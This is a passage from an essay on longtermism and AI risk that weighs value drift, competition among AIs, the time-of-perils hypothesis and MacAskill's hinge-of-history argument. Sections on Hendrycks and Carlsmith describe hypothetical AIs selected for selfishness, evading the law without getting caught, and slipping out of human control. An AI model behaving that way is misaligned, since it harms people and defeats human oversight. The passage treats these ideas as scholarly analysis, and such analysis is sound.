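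His examples show that long life is not enough, but they are weak evidence that deliberate preservation would fail. A firm changes because new people join it, and software changes because programmers rewrite it. An institution that kept exact copies of its original AI and regularly reset its systems would be doing something no firm has been able to do. It is harder to say whether it could keep up with rivals that did not take these steps.

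Hanson also thinks that protecting values from competition could be dangerous. MacAskill hopes for a long, safe period of moral debate before humanity does anything irreversible, and he considers international rules that would stop any one country from growing too populous. Hanson argues that a body strong enough to enforce such rules could also freeze its own values. He guesses that values will converge much faster under central regulators than under competition.

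### Natural selection among AIs

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that competition will change AI values for the worse. Natural selection needs only three conditions, formulated by the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals differ, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. None of them requires genes. AI systems will differ because customers adapt them to different jobs. New systems will resemble old ones because developers reuse code, data and designs, and companies will copy whichever systems work best.

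Hendrycks then argues that selection will favour selfishness, by which he means behaviour that spreads a system's own traits at the expense of others, with or without selfish intention. If one company tells its AI never to break the law and a less responsible company tells its AI not to get caught breaking it, the second AI has all the first one's options and more. It will therefore usually earn more, and competitors will imitate it. On this argument, a few developers who build altruistic AIs cannot solve the problem, because others will build less altruistic ones that outcompete them.

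A trait could spread much faster among AIs than among humans because AI generations could be much shorter. Suppose an unscrupulous variant makes up one in a million of a population and spreads 1% faster than the rest in each generation. It would need about 1,400 generations to become half of the population. That would take about 35,000 years for humans with 25-year generations, but less than four years for AI systems that replaced themselves daily. Hendrycks imagines generations that last minutes. Even a slight advantage could therefore transform a population of AIs before anyone had decided how to respond.

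By the same arithmetic, the unscrupulous variant would shrink if inspectors removed 2% of its systems in each generation. Selection favours whatever the environment rewards, and that environment includes customers, courts and regulators. Buyers may well prefer an AI that does not cheat them. Hendrycks himself says that worldwide coordination could prevent the competition on which selection depends, and he discusses institutions and limits on AI systems that might reduce the advantage of selfishness. The danger is greatest when the people who are supposed to stop cheating benefit from it, such as two governments that each want the most ruthless military AI.

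*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) extends the argument to an ecosystem of competing AIs that people may find hard to control in the long run. Its examples of selfish behaviour include AIs that help people to build successors that are more intelligent but harder to understand. The AIs need not intend to escape, because developers would choose the most useful assistant. But this section of the *Overview* draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, so it adds little independent support.

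### Whether good values can compete

In a 2025 talk, Carlsmith asked whether good values could survive competition even if everybody could align AI perfectly. He argued that humans will not be competitive workers for long, but that their values might still direct the work. A guard hired by a parent can protect a child without loving the child. In the same way, AIs could trade, build and fight on behalf of human ideals.

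The hopeful reply to Hendrycks depends on Christiano's "strategy-stealing assumption", that an agent with good values can copy whatever its most ruthless competitor does to gain resources, then use them for something better. For example, a utilitarian competing with an AI that wants paperclips should behave exactly as the AI does until it is time to use the resources. If so, values don't affect who wins, and selection can't favor some values over others.

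If two agents waste resources on a race to settle space, an agreement to slow down could help them both. Carlsmith thinks that better technology will probably make many such agreements possible. He is more worried about agents that win because of what they want. His extreme case is a "locust", which values growth and consumption for their own sake. On reaching a new galaxy, a locust might burn most of it to travel 1% faster to the next one. An agent that wanted the galaxy for anything else would refuse to do this, and it could not make a deal with the locust because the locust likes the race.

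Good values might suffer from less exotic disadvantages:

- An honest agent gives up the gains from lying and breaking promises.
- An agent that protects fragile human bodies has a weakness that its enemies can attack.
- An agent that wants its successors to share its values must spend resources on checking them, and an agent that does not care saves the money.

How much these handicaps matter depends on how long the race lasts. Suppose two agents start with equal resources, and the careful one grows by 1% less each year because it spends resources on checks. It would control about 27% of their combined resources after a century, and about 0.004% after a thousand years. If the powers divide the available resources early and can easily defend their shares, patient agents keep most of what they value. If attack is easy, or resources remain unclaimed for millions of years, the handicap can ruin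 them.

Finnveden and colleagues describe conditions under which selection on values would largely stop. Past inventions changed values partly by favouring some societies over others, as agriculture favoured hierarchy. This would end when there were no more major technologies to invent. It could end sooner if one coalition already dominated, because small advantages would not let its rivals catch up. Easy alignment would also reduce selection, as long as AI systems were equally good at gaining power whatever their final goals. These conditions are plausible together in a settled world but much less so in a divided one, so peace and stable values tend to depend on the same settlement.

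Carlsmith proposes preventing locusts by restricting competition, for example by forbidding anyone to create them. He admits that this could lead to tyranny or stagnation. He also considers whether an unrestricted future would be so bad, because locusts would need intelligence to build spaceships and solve new problems, and that intelligence might bring consciousness with it. He still thinks the best futures would need considerable limits on competition. The case for limits is strongest against values that are rare, recognisable and destructive, and weaker against small departures from today's morality, which is itself the product of centuries of drift and competition.

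### How drift changes the argument

Value drift need not make a civilisation more likely to die out. It could go on protecting itself from war and disease, since nearly any set of values gives its holders a reason to survive, and competition tends to eliminate values that do not. The people at risk are those whom the new values leave out. If power passed to AIs that competed until none of them cared about humans, the civilisation could outlast humans by a billion years.

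If values drift toward no fixed destination, the long-run outcome stays open and influence over it is spread across time. Suppose people alive now improve the values of the next century, and a tenth of the remaining effect fades every century after that. About 35% is left after ten centuries and almost nothing after a hundred. The total effect is worth as much as ten centuries of the full improvement. People born a million years from now could achieve as much by the same means. Without drift, a change that lasted through a future of ten million centuries would be worth a million times more.

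Drift has much less effect on the value of preventing extinction, because survival preserves every later century whatever its values are. If values drifted so far that the average century was worth a fifth as much as it would be under the founders' ideals, the value of the safe period would fall by a factor of five. That is small compared with the factor of ten thousand between a risk of 0.1% per century and one in ten million. So drift weakens the claim that we can choose the character of the future far more than the claim that we can decide whether humanity survives.

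If the fittest values always won the competition, whatever the starting point, neither our attempts to improve values nor our descendants' would last. The future's values would be settled without anyone having chosen them. The influential people would be those who could limit competition before that happened, and they might live during the AI transition or many centuries later.

A treaty could also forbid terminal wars and leave everything else open, much like the permanent weapons ban discussed earlier. The risk of extinction would be very low, as the third premise requires, and later generations would still decide what kind of civilisation to have. Some of their choices could be existential catastrophes, such as permanent tyranny, so the treaty would have to rule those out as well.

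## Whether the moment of highest risk is the moment of greatest influence

The first four premises of the AI argument describe how dangerous the transition is and what comes after it. The fifth is that people alive at the time can reduce the danger. Even if they can, the conclusion also requires that their efforts do far more good than similar efforts would in a safer century.

### The same effort in different centuries

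Thorstad's formulas in *High risk, low reward* calculate the value of an action taken now. He does not use them to compare the influence of different centuries, but that comparison can be derived from them in a few steps.

If risk is constant, cutting a century's risk by a fraction f is worth fv to the people who live in it, whichever century that is.

Now suppose that the risk is r for one century and r_l in every century after that. Surviving the peak is worth v/r_l, counting both the century itself and the safe period. A cut of the fraction f, which raises the chance of survival by fr, is therefore worth

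f × r × v/r_l

In a later century the risk is constant at r_l, so the same fractional cut is worth only fv. A cut in the high-risk century is therefore worth r/r_l times as much. That ratio is 200 if risk falls from 20% to 0.1%, and two million if it falls from 20% to one in ten million. A donor who wants to leave money for the safe period must also account for the 20% chance that nobody will be there to spend it, which raises the first ratio from 200 to 250.

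The difference disappears if we count percentage points instead. Surviving the current century is worth v/r_l in either era, so each percentage point of survival probability is worth the same in both, or 10v when r_l is 0.1%. The table uses this value of r_l and a peak risk of 20%.

| Action | In the peak century | In a later century |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the century's risk by a tenth | 20v | 0.1v |
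| Remove a hundredth of a percentage point | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Remove all of the century's risk | 200v | 1v |

The peak century's advantage therefore comes from having more risk to remove, twenty percentage points compared with a tenth of a point in a later century. MacAskill defines influence in terms of the good that a unit of resources can do, so the comparison depends on how many points a dollar removes in each century. If a dollar removes the same fraction of the risk in both, the peak century is 200 times as influential. If it removes the same number of points, the two are equally influential. If the points removed grow with the square root of the risk, the peak century is about 14 times as influential.

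A dollar probably removes more percentage points of risk when risk is high, because people will not yet have taken the cheapest precautions. The 0.1% risk that remains later would be what a rich and careful civilisation had failed to eliminate. But if AI workers made safety research very cheap, a later dollar would buy much more of it.

Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, quotes one of the few estimates of what reducing the risk costs. Greaves and MacAskill suggested that a billion dollars of carefully targeted spending has at least a one-in-100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. The figure rests on judgement, since nobody has measured how spending changes existential risk. If r_l is 0.1%, the billion dollars would be worth 0.01v, or one year of human life at the present scale, and would remove one part in 20,000 of a 20%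 risk. A billion dollars spent in the safe period would have to remove a hundredth of a century's risk to do as much good. If r_l is one in ten million, the billion dollars would be worth 100v today, and a later donor could do as much good per dollar only by eliminating a century's entire risk for $10 million.

### A danger that nobody can affect

The future can be decided in a century when nobody can influence the outcome. In the interview *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house* (Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Robert Wiblin imagined a century in which a random number generator is certain to determine the future. Much of the long-run variance would disappear once the generator ran, but an extra person or an extra dollar would make no difference. MacAskill agreed.

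The AI transition would resemble Wiblin's century if competition between companies and states made its course inevitable, or if alignment turned out to be either so easy that anyone would solve it or so hard that nobody could. Between these extremes, an outside effort matters most when the outcome is in doubt and modest extra work could change it.

Some efforts only postpone a catastrophe. Thorstad's formulas assume that people who escape disaster this century reach the safe period like everyone else. If a regulation stops a reckless company from releasing a dangerous system, but nine times out of ten another company releases one five years later, the regulation is worth about a tenth of what the formula gives. A delay can still be valuable if people use it to make the later system safer.

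Crowding may also reduce a person's influence when risk is highest. Ord has complained that the world spends more on ice cream than on reducing existential risk, and while that remains true, an extra dollar should do a lot of good. Spending will probably rise as the danger becomes obvious, because governments and companies will want to protect themselves. Suppose that cutting risk by a given fraction is worth 200 times more in the peak century than in a later one, and that the fractional cut from an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the total already spent. If the world also spent 200 times as much in the peak century, an extra dollar would do the same amount of good in both. In the interview, MacAskill suggested that the present might be a "Goldilocks" time for influence, because some people care about the long run but most do not. If so, the most influential people may be those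 who live shortly before the peak, when a few can foresee the danger and not many are working on it.

Rapid change can also reduce influence. MacAskill points out that people who care about the distant future have an advantage in stable times, since they can fund projects that pay off slowly and that nobody else wants. When growth is fast, they can't plan as far ahead because they can't predict which technologies will exist. This makes it harder to shape institutions that will outlast the transition, but it matters less for work that takes effect within a few years, such as testing AI systems before their release.

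### Knowing what to do

MacAskill doubts that we are unusually influential mainly because later people will know more. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that piles of straw produced mice. He could not have known that asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten humanity, and he would probably have thought slavery natural. Almost anyone today would want him to save his money for us instead of spending it on his own causes.

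The case is less clear for 1970, when people already knew about nuclear weapons. But scientists did not develop the idea of nuclear winter until the 1980s, and population ethics became a serious subject only after Parfit published *Reasons and Persons* in 1984. In the interview, MacAskill conceded that people in the 1950s could have learned about the dangers of AI and engineered diseases if they had looked hard enough, but he still thought they should have saved their resources. They would probably have spent them on nuclear security, and by Ord's estimates AI is about a hundred times more likely than nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe.

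This trend is a good reason to expect our successors to be wiser, but if the AI argument is right, they will have little risk left to remove. Suppose we have a 60% chance of choosing a project that works and a 40% chance of wasting the money, while people in the safe period always choose well. The peak century's advantage then falls from 200 to 120. If our mistakes raise the risk by as much as our successes lower it, the advantage falls to 40. It vanishes only if our choices are barely better than chance, with a 50.25% chance of lowering the risk and a 49.75% chance of raising it. That is not absurd for AI, given Nielsen's worry that work on alignment has sped up the race it was meant to make safe.

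A more realistic choice is between spending now and spending later in the same transition. People in 2035 may understand advanced AI much better than we do and still face most of the danger. At a 5% real return, a donor who waited ten years would also have 63% more money. Waiting is a mistake if the decisive events come before 2035, or if useful work takes a decade to produce results.

Greg Lewis raised a problem with this reasoning in a comment on the blog post that became MacAskill's paper. If sceptical people can never become more than about 1% confident that their own time is the most important, and they wait for stronger evidence, they will keep saving until humanity dies out. MacAskill agreed that people don't need high confidence to act, but he denied that a 1% credence justifies concentrating everything on the present, since people may well be just as confident fifty years from now.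 He preferred to spend some resources and save the rest, because the first dollars spent do the most good. Lewis's point is a strong argument against always waiting, but it doesn't establish how much to spend.

### A second peak

The argument also assumes that no later century is as dangerous as ours. Suppose that this century and the next each carry a 20% risk, and that the risk falls to 0.1% after that. By the formula for two perilous centuries, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 16v. For people who reach the second century, cutting its risk by a tenth is worth 20v, because they have no further high-risk century to survive. The first century therefore has about 80% as much influence as the second.

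That comparison values each century's cut from the standpoint of that century. Seen from today, the second century's cut counts only if humanity reaches that century, which has a probability of 80%, so it is worth 0.8 × 20v = 16v, the same as the first century's. Humanity must survive both peaks to reach safety, so cutting either risk by a tenth helps equally. The choice between them then depends on other factors, such as knowledge and investment returns. Money invested at 5% would grow about 130-fold in a century, which would strongly favour saving, provided that the money and people willing to spend it well survived the first peak.

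The result depends heavily on the size of the later peak. If the second century's risk is 50%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth only about 10v, compared with 50v for people who cut the second century's risk by a tenth. If the second century's risk is 5%, the figures are about 19v and 5v. If there were ten equal peaks of 20%, people in the first would have about 13% of the influence of people in the last.

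Even so, people in any of these peaks would be far more influential than people in the millions of safe centuries that might follow. A second peak is therefore a serious objection to the claim that we are the most influential people ever, but a weak objection to the claim that we are among the most influential. MacAskill thinks the weaker claim leaves open the practical question of whether to use resources now, because anyone who expects a more influential time to come could try to pass resources on to people living then.

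### How sure we must be that risk will fall

So far the calculations have taken the fall in risk for granted. Suppose that somebody puts this century's risk at 20% and considers an action that would cut it by a tenth. If risk drops to 0.01% per century after this one, the action is worth 200v. If risk stays at 20% forever, it is worth 0.1v. For a person with credence p that the fall will happen, the expected value is

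200v × p + 0.1v × (1 − p)

The table gives the results for this case, and for a fall to one in ten million, where success is worth 200,000v.

| Credence that risk will fall | Fall to 0.01% per century | Fall to one in ten million |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20v | 20,000v |
| 1% | 2.1v | 2,000v |
| 0.1% | 0.3v | 200v |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1v | 2.1v |
| 1 in a million | 0.1v | 0.3v |

If we have a 10% credence that risk will fall to 0.01%, that possibility accounts for almost all of the action's value. If our credence is one in a million, it adds almost nothing, and the action is worth about as much as on the simple model. At a credence of about one in 2,000, the possibility that risk falls and the possibility that it doesn't contribute equally.

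The credence that humanity will reach a lasting safe period matters most in the calculation because people disagree about it so much. For someone who can cut this century's risk by a tenth, doubling the estimate of that risk only doubles the value of the safe period. Shulman thinks humanity is more than 50% likely to reach a robustly safe state, while Thorstad doubts that the strongest versions of the time-of-perils hypothesis obviously deserve even one chance in a quadrillion.

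The right-hand column may misleadingly appear to avoid this problem. A fall to one in ten million is a stronger claim than a fall to 0.01%, so it deserves less credence. If it is a thousand times less likely, its larger reward gives no advantage.

Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, argues that if one credible model implies enormous stakes and deserves a credence of 1%, the expected stakes are enormous, even if every other model implies low ones. On this view, a critic must show that a large fall in risk is vanishingly unlikely, not just improbable. The table supports this argument within its limits, since at a 1% credence the action is worth about twenty times what it is without the fall.

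A commenter on Chappell's essay argued that a credence of 10⁻²⁰ that risk will fall sounds wildly overconfident, but so does a credence of 10%. Even the 10% requires believing that if humanity reaches some distant century, its chance of dying out in that century is almost nil. He later withdrew the objection because he realised that the future has infinite expected value even if risk in the Nth century falls only in proportion to 1/N, and an estimate of 1/N never looks overconfident.

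His first thought was better than the retraction suggests. If the risk is one in five this century, one in six in the next, one in seven after that, and so on, the expected length of the future is infinite, but only because of extremely distant centuries. Over the next ten million centuries, humanity would survive about 58 on average, and cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth only about 1.5v. For that cut to have astronomical value within the lifetime of the Earth, risk would have to fall much faster, and we would need much more confidence about distant centuries to expect that.

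### Whether tiny probabilities should decide

If we rank options by expected value, even a tiny chance of a good outcome is better than any certain benefit, provided the outcome is good enough. Many people reject this implication, and philosophers call theories that have it fanatical. In a standard example, a stranger demands your wallet and promises to create 10³⁰ happy lives in return. If you give his story one chance in 10²⁰, handing over the wallet creates ten billion happy lives in expectation, but most people would keep the wallet.

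Thorstad argues that defenders of longtermism come close to this when they fall back on a small credence without giving new evidence for it. He points out that anyone can invent more high-stakes possibilities, such as a future in which everyone must listen to Christmas carols forever, or one in which a dictator named Carol tortures all living beings. Critics of Pascal's wager similarly argued that for every god who rewards belief, we can imagine one who punishes it. Most detailed claims about the distant future must have tiny probabilities because they exclude one another.

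Chappell replied that he had allowed for possibilities that cancel each other out. He dismisses the wallet thief by giving the promise a vanishingly small credence, and thinks scenarios in which humanity becomes safe are far more believable. He also objected that Thorstad treats his own sense of what is implausible as the default others must argue against. Chappell is right that the arithmetic doesn't require the fall in risk to be probable, but it also can't establish how much credence to give that fall, as Thorstad points out. The AI argument includes reasons to expect a fall, such as stable institutions run by AI, so it has more support than an invented dictator.

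One way to avoid fanaticism is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. The Marquis de Condorcet suggested about one in 100,000, the mathematician Émile Borel one in a million, and the philosopher Bradley Monton about one in two quadrillion. Greaves and MacAskill answer that reducing existential risk would pass any reasonable threshold, at least for society as a whole. Cycling 35 miles or driving 500 carries about a one-in-a-million chance of death, and people don't consider it fanatical to wear a helmet when cycling.

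Their own estimate shows how much depends on the credence that risk will fall. If a billion dollars has a one-in-100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, and there is a 10% chance that risk will then fall, the money has a one-in-a-million chance of securing a long and safe future, which is exactly Borel's threshold. With a one-in-a-million chance that risk will fall, the money's chance drops to one in 100 billion, which is far below Borel's threshold but above Monton's.

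Pooling efforts helps with only part of this. A single donation has a tiny chance of success partly because it is a small share of a large undertaking. If everyone together could halve a 20% risk, their joint chance of averting a catastrophe would be 10%. But if the credence that risk will later fall is one in a million, their joint chance of securing the safe future is still only one in ten million. Cooperation cannot reduce this doubt, because it is about what the world is like.

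Any threshold for ignoring small probabilities needs a rule for grouping dangers together, and different rules lead to different conclusions about what to ignore. Suppose humanity faces a million independent dangers, each with a one-in-ten-million chance of destroying it. If humanity ignores them all because each is below Borel's limit, it is ignoring a combined risk of about 9.5%. MacAskill lists how to evaluate tiny probabilities of enormous value among the questions for which we have no good theory.

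Other people are averse to risk, and would rather save one life for certain than take a 1% chance of saving 110. In the interview, MacAskill asked such people to imagine learning either that an existential catastrophe had occurred but they had saved dozens of lives, or that there had been no catastrophe and they had achieved nothing. Anyone who hopes for the second cares more about how the world goes than about making the difference themselves. This undermines the desire for a guaranteed personal impact as a reason to avoid long shots, but it is no objection to someone who refuses, on reflection, to let tiny probabilities govern choices about the world.

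Thorstad's more practical objection is that small credences multiply. Someone who gives the fall in risk a 10% chance may also give only a 10% chance each to the future population being vast, the future being good, and a moral theory that counts all this being correct. If these are independent, they divide the value by 10,000. A fall to 0.01% per century, worth 200v before these discounts, then adds only 0.02v, less than the 0.1v that the action is worth anyway. A fall to one in ten million still adds 20v. Some moral arguments for putting the future first require it to be much more important than everything else, so smaller discounts are enough to defeat them.

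## Whether a single peak in our own time is too unlikely to believe

Whether reducing risk now has astronomical value depends largely on how likely we think it is that risk will later fall permanently. There are two objections to giving this more than a tiny prior probability, which is the probability a claim deserves before we look at the particular evidence for it.

MacAskill objects that the AI argument places us at the most influential moment of a very long future. Thorstad, in the forum discussion of his 2022 paper, objects to the path it predicts for risk, which rises, drops to almost nothing and stays there. Either objection can apply without the other. If risk were going to peak in the year 9000 and then vanish, Thorstad's objection would be just as strong, but MacAskill's would not apply because we would not be living at the peak. If every century were fairly dangerous and ours were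 the most dangerous, only MacAskill's would apply.

### The odds of being among the most influential

MacAskill relies on Bostrom's self-sampling assumption, that before considering the evidence we should reason as if we were random members of the whole population. For example, a person who knows only that she is one of Scotland's 5.4 million people should think she has a 100 in 5.4 million chance of being among its hundred funniest.

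In Bostrom's calculation, 10¹⁶ people could yet live on Earth alone. If humanity also settled one in every thousand stars in the Milky Way, with as many people around each, the total would be about 10²⁴, or a trillion trillion. The prior probability that we are among the million most influential people would then be one in a million trillion, about the chance of being dealt three royal flushes in a row. With only a hundred trillion people to come, it would be one in 100 million.

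We often accept very improbable things on modest evidence. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about one in 10⁶⁸, yet we believe it when we see it. But if the cards come out in perfect order, suit by suit, we suspect that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill calls such a result "fishy", because another fairly likely explanation fits it better. He thinks the claim that we live at the hinge of history is fishy too, since poor reasoning would explain why our time seems so special. People notice the events around them more than distant ones, and those who want more work on extinction risk have a motive to overstate it. People have also made similar claims before, as when the Qin statesman Li Si urged his king in the third century BC to conquer the rival states, calling it "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

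A Bayes factor measures the strength of evidence by how many times more likely that evidence would be if a claim were true than if it were false. MacAskill gives a randomised trial that just reaches the usual standard of significance a factor of about 3, and by convention a factor of 100 is decisive. Raising a probability from one in 100 million to 10% takes a factor of about 10 million.

Suppose the case for a hinge would convince careful people in every century that really was one, and also in 5% of the centuries that were not. Being convinced then has a Bayes factor of 20, which raises a prior of one in 100 million only to one in 5 million. Raising it to about one in ten takes a Bayes factor of 10 million, so the case would have to mislead people in no more than one ordinary century in ten million. No chain of reasoning about the far future could be that reliable. If the prior really is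 one in 100 million, MacAskill is right whatever the details of the AI argument, so the dispute is mainly about the prior.

### Mogensen's reply on the prior

Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill addresses a different claim from Parfit's. Parfit thought our time was decisive because humanity might not survive it. MacAskill's version assumes that humanity goes on to fill the galaxy, so anyone who knew that version was true would see no urgency in preventing extinction.

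Mogensen suggests claiming instead that the *expected* future population is astronomical, and he shows that the low prior then no longer follows. Let N be the number of people in millions. If we knew N, our chance of being in the top million would be 1/N. Since we don't, we should average 1/N over its possible values. This average can be far larger than 1 divided by the average of N, because small populations contribute most to the average of 1/N, while large populations contribute most to the average of N. If there is a 10% chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last, the prior is at least 0.1 × 1/7,700, or one in 77,000, which is thirteen orders of magnitude above MacAskill's figure.

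Almost all of that probability comes from worlds where humanity dies out. Suppose the other 90% is the probability of a future with a trillion trillion people. Someone who reasoned this way and then learned she was in the top million would have to conclude, at odds of more than ten trillion to one, that humanity was about to end. Mogensen's correction therefore makes it easier to believe that we are unusually influential, but not that we are both unusually influential and have a vast future ahead.

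The correction also depends on rejecting a second principle, the self-indication assumption, on which the fact that we exist favours worlds with more people in proportion to their number. Under this principle, a world with n million people gets its original probability P(n) multiplied by n/E(N), where E(N) is the average of N. The prior is then

Σ (1/n) × (n/E(N)) × P(n) = 1/E(N)

which is the tiny figure Mogensen set out to correct. MacAskill accepts the self-indication assumption, so the reply will not move him. The point about Parfit's meaning stands either way.

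Mogensen also considers how we compare with people in the past. At least 100 billion people have already lived, so the chance of being among the million most influential so far is at most one in 100,000. He thinks this adds little to MacAskill's case, because whether to spend or save depends on how we compare with later people, and because MacAskill himself believes we are more influential than anyone before us.

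### What we know about being early

We also know more about ourselves than the fact that we exist. If the future is long, we live very near its beginning, and MacAskill accepts that two features of our time count as evidence that it is pivotal. All of humanity lives on one planet, so any person's resources are a larger share of the total than they would be in a civilisation spread between stars. A message can also reach nearly everyone at once, whereas messages between stars would take years.

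Economic growth is also unusually fast, and it cannot last. If the world economy grew by only 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would produce about 10¹⁹ times today's output for every atom in the galaxy. Dangerous inventions probably arrive faster in a period of rapid growth, and MacAskill considers this the best argument that we live at the hinge of history. He says that anyone who sees a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in such a period should give at least a 10% chance to its falling in the 10,000 years around ours. He accepts that the most influential people may well live in the next few thousand years, but he doesn't think this argument favours us over people born in 2300.

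Ord went further in comments on the blog version of MacAskill's paper. He proposed replacing the uniform prior with a Jeffreys prior, a standard starting point for estimating the unknown chance of an event. A simple way to apply it is to treat the hinge as an event that happens once, with the same unknown chance in every century. If it has not happened in n centuries, the chance that it happens in the next is

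1/(2n + 2)

*Homo sapiens* has lasted about 2,000 centuries, which gives a probability of 1 in 4,002. Counting only the roughly 100 centuries since farming began gives 1 in 202.

MacAskill rejects the proposal partly because the answer depends so much on where the count starts. He adds that it would have predicted a hinge in the past, and the formula does imply a chance of about 99% that the event would have come within the first 2,000 centuries. The proposal also treats "most influential" differently from "funniest" or "most beautiful", and unless it is changed, it gives inconsistent probabilities to different hypotheses.

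These are good objections to a general rule about superlatives. They are weaker against a prior for extinction or value lock-in, since each can happen only once and we can see that neither has happened yet. MacAskill agrees that earlier people are more likely to be influential, but he wants to count this as evidence instead of building it into the prior. The final credence should be about the same either way.

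The table gives several starting points and the Bayes factor that would raise each to 10%.

| How the prior is set | Prior | Bayes factor needed |
|---|---|---|
| Top million of a trillion trillion people | 1 in 10¹⁸ | about 10¹⁷ |
| Top million of a hundred trillion people | 1 in 100 million | about 11 million |
| Jeffreys prior, 2,000 centuries | 1 in 4,002 | about 445 |
| 10% spread evenly over the 100 centuries around ours | 1 in 1,000 | 111 |
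| Jeffreys prior, 100 centuries | 1 in 202 | about 22 |
| Most influential of the next ten centuries | 1 in 10 | 1 |

The first two rows are about individuals, and the others are about centuries. Even if the million most influential people were all alive today, a person picked at random would have about a one in 8,000 chance of being among them, but people can check whether they have the money and knowledge that would make them likely candidates.

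The last row matters most for a donor, who can probably pass money on for a thousand years at most. MacAskill concedes that this restricted claim is much more plausible from the outset. He still objects that people in the next few centuries will also live on one planet at a time of fast growth. That is fair, but the AI argument relies on a more specific event, the arrival of transformative AI, which people born in 2300 will not live through if it happens by 2060.

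### How far MacAskill's objection reaches

On the Value Lock-In view, a few decades or a century determine almost everything about the future, and MacAskill finds it astonishing that we would be living in that period. He grants that the Time of Perils view may not imply that one short period is so decisive. If humanity survived a dangerous century and its values kept changing, people in the safe centuries could still do a great deal of good or harm by shaping those values, and might even be more influential than we are. The objection is therefore strongest against a transition that ends with one AI system fixing the future, and weaker against one that ends with a treaty against wars that could end humanity and leaves the rest of the future open.

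In Thorstad's formulas, the value of cutting this century's risk depends on the size of the cut and the future it protects, not on how influential we are compared with everyone else who will ever live. If later people turned out to be more influential, that would matter for a different decision, because it would be a reason to save some money for them, but it would not make the cut worth less.

MacAskill considers the possibility that our time is enormously influential but not the most influential. He replies that this is incompatible with the Bostrom–Yudkowsky story, in which the arrival of superintelligence is decisive for everything afterwards. Anyone who finds it incredible that ours is the most influential time must therefore doubt the story. In his later essay *Persistent Path-Dependence*, however, he estimated that the variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this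 century. If the variance fell evenly to zero over ten million centuries, each century would account for one part in ten million. Variance is not the same as influence, but he evidently thinks there is strong enough evidence to set this century far apart from an average one.

### Whether influence has been rising

MacAskill's inductive argument, which does not depend on priors, projects the past growth of knowledge, and of influence with it, into the future. As a check, he considers only the good that people could do for their contemporaries. Those opportunities have improved too, since nobody in the 1920s could buy cheap life-saving medicines for the world's poorest people. He also points out that Parfit's belief that we live at the hinge of history fits badly with Parfit's hope that moral thought has barely begun.

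Mogensen makes several criticisms:

- The argument starts from the claim that we are more influential than anyone before us. By the self-sampling assumption that claim has a low prior too, and MacAskill does little to show that influence also rose between one earlier era and the next.
- Earlier people can affect everything that later people do, so it is surprising that influence should rise at all. It can do so only because MacAskill leaves out investment, and he does not draw that line clearly. Spending time to recruit impartial altruists counts as investment, while changing a society's values through its religion seems to count as direct spending. If investment meant any spending aimed at the distant future, longtermists would do nothing else.
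- MacAskill measures expected good with our probabilities. By that measure, ignorance and bad morals in 1600 did not reduce the good that people could have done, only their chance of choosing it.
- The trend tracks the wrong quantity. A donor needs to know whether spending beats investing, and the good done by each may have risen together. If both had tripled since 1900, the rise would be no reason to save.

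Mogensen suggests a fix for the problem about probabilities. We could ask what someone in 1600 would have chosen, given her beliefs, if she had been trying to do the most good by direct spending, and then judge that choice by our own beliefs. This captures what MacAskill seems to mean and keeps his comparison between 1600 and today. The criticism about the wrong quantity is harder to answer.

A simpler weakness is that anything that peaks has been rising beforehand, so a rising trend is poor evidence that no peak is near. For example, a girl who has grown taller every year for fourteen years will soon stop growing. MacAskill accepts that the growth of knowledge must slow, and that altruists should then spend much of their money at especially pivotal moments. Under the AI argument, risk falls after the transition, so influence would fall too, even while knowledge kept growing.

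### An unusual path for risk

Thorstad's objection does not depend on how our century ranks in history. On the time-of-perils hypothesis, he says, risk stayed moderate for a long time, has recently risen, will soon fall to an almost unnoticeable level and will never rise again. Few quantities in nature behave like this. Before hearing any reason to expect this pattern, he would give it less than one chance in a million, and perhaps less than one in a billion. He thinks this low prior leaves the question open, but that any confidence in the hypothesis has to come from an argument.

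Another participant in the forum discussions replied that a path can seem unlikely only in comparison with others, and set out the rivals:

- Risk has always been low and still is.
- Risk has always been high.
- Risk was low, has become high and will stay high.
- Risk was low, has become high and will be low again.

Thorstad's paper assumes for the sake of argument that risk is high now, which rules out the first path, where risk is still low. Our survival over some 2,000 centuries rules out the second, where risk has always been high. The remaining two paths share the surprising part, a sudden rise in risk, and differ in whether the risk then stays high or falls. The participant saw no reason to find a permanently high risk much more natural than a temporary one, and thought that without such a reason the last path, where risk falls, should keep a probability of at least 10%.

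The comparison with dangers to a single person partly supports this. Someone who survives a gunshot or an infection usually returns to about her old risk of death, and hardly anyone faces a one-in-four risk of dying in period after period. But the comparison also counts against the AI argument, because a survivor's risk rarely falls far below its old level, whereas a post-transition risk of one in ten million per century would be a thousand times lower than even Ord's estimate of natural risk.

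Another participant pointed out that the list of paths was too short. Risk might also oscillate, wander at random or keep climbing, and most of these paths keep the average high. If large changes are rare, the present level will probably last. Thorstad's hypothesis also covers only part of the fourth path, because it requires the danger to be brief and the later risk to be very low. The first participant conceded that oscillation was a large omission and, on reflection, thought priors alone might justify being 90% to 99.9% sure that the hypothesis is false, but not 99.999% sure. That range seems about right for a fall to historical levels. The prior for a fall to one in ten million should be lower still, though nobody has a principled way to say by how much.

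Both sides agreed that it is odd to judge a risk that comes from technology without considering technology. A risk can fall and stay low if something causes it to. Smallpox killed people for many centuries, and nobody has caught it since 1978, although laboratories still hold the virus. In the AI argument, the cause would be an institution that AI systems keep in force. If that cause is plausible, a permanent fall in extinction risk would not be a strange coincidence, and Thorstad's low prior matters much less.

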